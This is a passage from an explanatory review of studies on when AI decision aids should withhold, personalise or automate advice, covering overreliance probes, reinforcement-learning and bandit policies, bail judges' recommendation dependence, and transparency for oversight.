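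Easy probes separated people better than hard ones (p = 0.015), probably because almost anyone might accept a wrong answer to a hard puzzle. After two probes, which took about six minutes, a statistical model correctly placed 92% of people in the more reliant or less reliant half. Adding response times and personality traits didn't improve the prediction.

The 92% may overstate how well probes predict what someone will do next. The paper's introduction describes the result as a prediction of later behaviour, but its methods divide people into two halves by their overreliance in the first ten minutes, when the probes also took place. In the researchers' earlier experiments, only about seven in ten people seem to have stayed in the same half from one part of a session to the next.

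The researchers then designed a policy for each half, using data from the mixed condition of their earlier study. For each combination of person, puzzle difficulty and AI certainty, they chose the type of assistance that had produced the most accurate answers, or the quickest answers when several types were similarly accurate.

| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More reliant people | AI-before | No advice |
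| Less reliant people | AI-after on easy puzzles, AI-before on hard ones | AI-before |

"Uncertain" meant the recommendation was wrong, and "certain" meant it was the best or a suboptimal one. The policy for more reliant people therefore hid every wrong recommendation, which a real system could do only if it always knew when it was wrong. Less reliant people saw the wrong recommendations because the earlier data suggested they could reject them and still finish quickly.

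In the second experiment, each person got one of four policies after two probes. The table shows their average score minus the AI's own.

| Policy after the probes | More reliant people | Less reliant people |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for their own half | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Designed for the other half | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| AI-before on every puzzle | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Mixed presentation | −0.10 | +0.09 |

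More reliant people did significantly better with their own policy than with any other. For less reliant people, the differences were not significant, and neither was the overall advantage of personalising (p = 0.11).

These results make a good case for hiding wrong advice but a weak one for identifying who overrelies. Less reliant people did well with the policy meant for the more reliant half. They also found it more helpful than any other policy and solved puzzles faster with it than with the policy meant for them. If everyone had received it, the average score would have been about 0.06 above the AI's, compared with 0.04 for personalised policies, and the average time per puzzle would have fallen from 42 seconds to about 37.

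Sorting people by how carefully they check advice might be more useful if the AI's errors can't be predicted with certainty. Withholding uncertain advice from everyone would remove some good recommendations that people who check carefully could have used.

### When earlier advice changes later behaviour

Comparing the two experiments suggests that a policy's effect depends on what people saw before it. In the first, less reliant people had ten minutes of mixed presentation and afterwards followed 22% of the wrong advice they saw. In the second, less reliant people had about six minutes of it, and those who then got their own policy followed 41%. Swaroop and colleagues think that the longer period taught people to check the AI's answer and that they kept checking after the policy changed.

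Judging by the standard errors, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p ≈ 0.007). But the difference came from an exploratory analysis of two separate experiments. The first also sorted people by ten minutes of behaviour and the second by only two probes, so the "less reliant" group in the second probably included more people who usually overrely.

If the difference is real, it is a problem for the policy. The policy was based on data from people who got advice on two thirds of the puzzles and could mostly reject wrong advice. But it gave less reliant people advice on every puzzle, and many of them stopped rejecting it.

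This problem appeared when the policy was tried on new people, but no comparison varied only the frequency of advice. The researchers suggest that future systems should account for the assistance a person has already seen.

### Choosing between an answer, a hint and nothing

A system that withholds its recommendation can still give some help. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, they chose either pilates, tai chi and yoga or running, dancing and rope skipping for Daniel, a 31-year-old who wants to lose weight and become more flexible.

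On each question, the system could do one of four things:

- recommend a set and explain why
- give only the explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- offer a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation
- give no help

Showing an explanation alone was an option because *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) had found that people learned about a task from explanations alone but not from explanations that came with a recommendation. To use an explanation by itself, they had to work out which answer it supported.

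The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. They described each situation by five things: the consideration that decided the question (such as safety or the person's goal), whether the AI was right, the participant's need for cognition, their initial knowledge, and their record on similar questions. This gave 64 possible situations. The reward combined accuracy on the current question with accuracy on a later question without help:

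reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later.

The program kept a table with a value for each kind of help in each situation. After each recorded decision, it adjusted the relevant value:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value).

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set both λ and γ to zero. The program then estimated how often people were right with each kind of help in each situation, and chose the best kind. To maximise learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

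The training data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly assigned help. That is 3,408 decisions for 256 combinations of situation and help, or about 13 each. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so combinations with a wrong AI had about seven decisions each. With so few, a kind of help that leads to 60% accuracy could easily appear to lead to 40% or 80%.

In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants nevertheless made significantly better decisions with the accuracy policy than with a recommendation and explanation on every question, an explanation alone on every question, or randomly chosen help. The learning policy produced more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition.

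Some of the accuracy policy's success must come from knowing when the AI was wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. This knowledge could help a lot even if the system knew nothing about its users. In these experiments, the AI was right on 71% of questions. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone, on easy and hard questions alike, and adopts half of the recommendations they see. With constant advice, they would be right about 68% of the time. If the system hid every wrong recommendation, they would be right about 77% of the time.

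In the same study, people with a low need for cognition rarely pressed the button for help, while those with a high need were more than twice as likely to press it. Offering advice on request can therefore withhold it from some people and not others, even though everyone has the same button.

In principle, reinforcement learning can account for advice losing influence as it becomes more common, because it can include an action's effects on later decisions. But the accuracy policy set γ to zero, which excluded those effects, and none of the 64 situations included how much advice a person had already seen. During training, people automatically saw a full recommendation on somewhat more than a quarter of the questions. A policy that changed this frequency could change how people respond, and the program would have no way to predict that change.

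The policy still beat the alternatives in the two later experiments despite this, but those experiments don't show whether each kind of help worked as well as predicted from the training data. Adding a record of recent advice, such as "often" or "rarely", would help the program learn about scarcity, but it would double the number of situations and leave only about seven training decisions per combination.

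### Learning about one user at a time

These policies sort people into two groups, so they can't adapt to someone who doesn't behave like the rest of their group. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user and learns which form of support suits them, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts.

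Modiste uses a contextual bandit, a method for choosing between options while learning how good they are. For each case, it estimates how likely the user is to make a mistake with each form of support. It usually chooses the form with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more. It then checks whether the user was right and updates its estimates.

This should help most when people differ in where they need support. One doctor might need help with rare diseases and another with common ones, so no single policy would suit both. Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on image and language tasks, with simulated and real users, and report that using support appropriately had benefits in practice.

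But a system would need about 80 cases from one person with each form of support to reliably tell a 20% error rate from a 40% one. A bandit algorithm can start using the better form more often before then, but it will sometimes pick the wrong one. The system also needs the correct answers, which courts and hospitals may not have for months, if ever.

As Buçinca and colleagues point out, contextual bandits treat each decision as independent of the others. That assumption fails if the scarcity effect exists. Early on, the bandit tries several forms of support, so the AI's prediction is fairly rare. If the user does well with it, the bandit shows it more often, and the user may then start to ignore it.

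An online system keeps collecting data, so it can detect when a form of support stops working. To do this quickly, it must give recent cases more weight and keep trying the alternatives. Better overall performance can't show whether the system has detected such a change. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the same user responded differently to the same advice early and late.

### Automating some cases and assisting on others

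A system can also decide some cases itself and leave the rest to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to choose between automating a case, assisting a person with it and leaving the person to work alone. They tested it by asking people to judge whether statements were true or false. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

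The method depends on a function *V*(*x*), the probability that people classify a statement correctly when the AI estimates a probability *x* that the statement is true. If the AI's estimates are accurate, people who always followed them would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Suppose people who see an estimate of 95% classify 85% of those statements correctly. They are ignoring the AI too often, and automating those cases would raise accuracy to 95%.

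Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI was confident, people made less effort but still did worse than if they had simply followed it. The main reason was that they were overconfident in their own information, not that they had too little confidence in the AI. Showing advice less often might make people notice it more, but that wouldn't necessarily correct their overconfidence.

The shape of *V* also determines whether a system should hide any of the AI's information. Suppose the AI gives half of a set of statements a 60% chance of being true and the other half 90%. The system could hide the difference by showing 75% for every statement. That helps only if *V*(0.75) is higher than the average of *V*(0.6) and *V*(0.9). In this experiment *V* was convex (it curved upwards), so hiding the difference could only reduce accuracy.

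The researchers used *V* to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them in a second stage.

| When the AI is confident | When the AI is uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Person sees its estimate | Best policy |
| AI decides | Person works alone | No significant difference from the best |
| Person sees its estimate | Person sees its estimate | Best policy without automation |
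| Person sees one of three signals | Person sees one of three signals | No significant difference from the exact estimate |
| Person works alone | Person works alone | Significantly worse than with the estimate |

The prediction for every policy was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, withholding its advice on the rest made almost no difference. But when people had to make every decision, they did better with advice than without it, so withholding confident advice made sense only if the AI decided those cases itself.

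This method assumes that *V* doesn't depend on the policy. A person who sees "90%" must respond the same way whether they see such estimates on every case or only occasionally. Of the methods here, this one had the most demanding test of that kind of assumption, because the researchers predicted the accuracy of new policies before trying them. But each policy gave people advice on either all of their cases or none. The predictions based on *V* were accurate when the kind of advice changed, but the researchers didn't test them on people who got advice on only some cases.

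Researchers could test for the scarcity effect directly by giving two groups advice on the cases that any learned policy selects. One group would get no other advice, while the other would also get advice on the remaining cases. Comparing how much the groups relied on the advice in the selected cases would show whether the extra advice reduced that reliance.

The value of assisting people also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues used the same *V* to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would leave a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On tasks like this one, deciding when to withhold advice may soon matter mainly where people want a human to make the final decision.

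### Advice that people feel obliged to follow

The fact-checkers followed the AI too little, but some professionals may follow it too much because they fear the consequences of overruling it. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face more criticism if the defendant commits a crime than one who had no recommendation. Economists call this recommendation dependence. The advice changes the consequences a person expects from a decision, as well as what they believe about the case.

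Suppose a judge considers a needless detention and a release that ends in a violation equally bad. If the risk of a violation is *p*, the expected cost of release is *p* and the expected cost of detention is 1 − *p*, so the judge should release anyone with a risk below 50%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge expects enough blame to double the cost of a release that goes wrong. The judge will release the defendant only if

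2*p* < 1 − *p*,

which means a risk below 33%. Even after taking the algorithm's information into account, the judge will detain people with a risk between 33% and 50% whom it would be better to release.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame if something went wrong, though Albright describes the results only as consistent with a change in the consequences of certain decisions.

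One remedy is for the algorithm to recommend release when the risk is clearly low, recommend detention when it is clearly high, and otherwise give no recommendation. The judge then gets advice where it is most useful and can decide the close cases without fear of contradicting the algorithm. In theory, if withholding a recommendation exposes the judge to no extra blame, there is always some rule of this kind that does at least as well on average as the person alone or the algorithm alone. A cautious version gives a recommendation only when following it would almost certainly lead to a better decision than the person would have made alone.

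Hiding a risk score also loses information, so it harms anyone who would have used the score well. This explains why showing all the advice worked best in the fact-checking experiment, where participants put too much weight on their own judgment, a problem that withholding advice can't correct.

Rarer recommendations could make the blame problem worse. If an algorithm recommends detention for half of all defendants, a judge may feel free to disagree. If it does so for only one in 20, each recommendation implies a higher risk, so it is sensible to follow it more often. But releasing one of those few defendants might also look more reckless if things go wrong. If the extra blame doubled, the judge in the example would detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The extra blame is fixed in the theory, and Albright's comparison of cases with and without recommendations doesn't show how blame changes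 with how often recommendations are made.

### What should users know about silence?

Silence can mean that the AI has low confidence in its answer, that its answer matches the user's, or that the system predicts the user will do better alone. Confusing these meanings could be dangerous. Suppose an AI checks medical scans and gives no advice on the ambiguous ones, where tumours are most common. A doctor who took silence to mean "nothing found" would take less care over the scans most likely to show a tumour. A message that the AI has no reliable advice on this scan would prevent that mistake.

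The experiments on learned policies don't show how people respond when they know the rule. Buçinca and colleagues told the people who supplied their training data only that they would sometimes get help from an error-prone AI still under development. Noti and Chen told people more about why advice appeared, which seems to have made little difference to how much advice they accepted. This suggests a system could explain its general rule without losing much of the benefit.

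However, some rules would stop working if people understood them. Suppose a policy learned to give an explanation without a recommendation mainly when the AI was wrong. On the exercise questions, which had two possible answers, a user who discovered this could work out which answer the explanation supported and choose the other. Their accuracy would rise without their thinking any harder, and the data used to train the policy would no longer reflect how they behave.

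Rules tailored to each user are harder to explain. Some people would resent an honest explanation such as "You are seeing less advice because you rely on it too much", and others might reject good advice to prove it wrong. Praise is also risky, because in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, people who read that they were better than a language model at some topics also consulted it less on other topics. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment responded to missing advice differently from everyone else, so the same explanation may not suit every user.

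Probe questions raise a more serious difficulty because they work by misleading people. A wrong recommendation about a real patient could cause harm, unlike a wrong medicine for a fictional alien. Swaroop and colleagues note that doctors would recognise a fake patient, which would defeat the purpose. A hospital could instead use old cases with known outcomes during training, and tell staff that some recommendations will be deliberately wrong without saying which. Staff might then be more careful, so the probes would reveal less about their usual habits.

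Openness also matters for oversight. In an article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca says rules such as the European Union's AI Act assume that putting a person in charge will reduce an AI's errors. But that person can't judge whether withholding advice was a mistake without knowing what the AI would have recommended. A system could record each recommendation it withholds so auditors can compare it with the outcome.

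The system could also show a small, random share of the advice it would normally withhold, and tell users that it does so. Comparing these cases with similar ones where it withheld advice would show whether withholding still helps, even if people's habits have changed since the system was trained.
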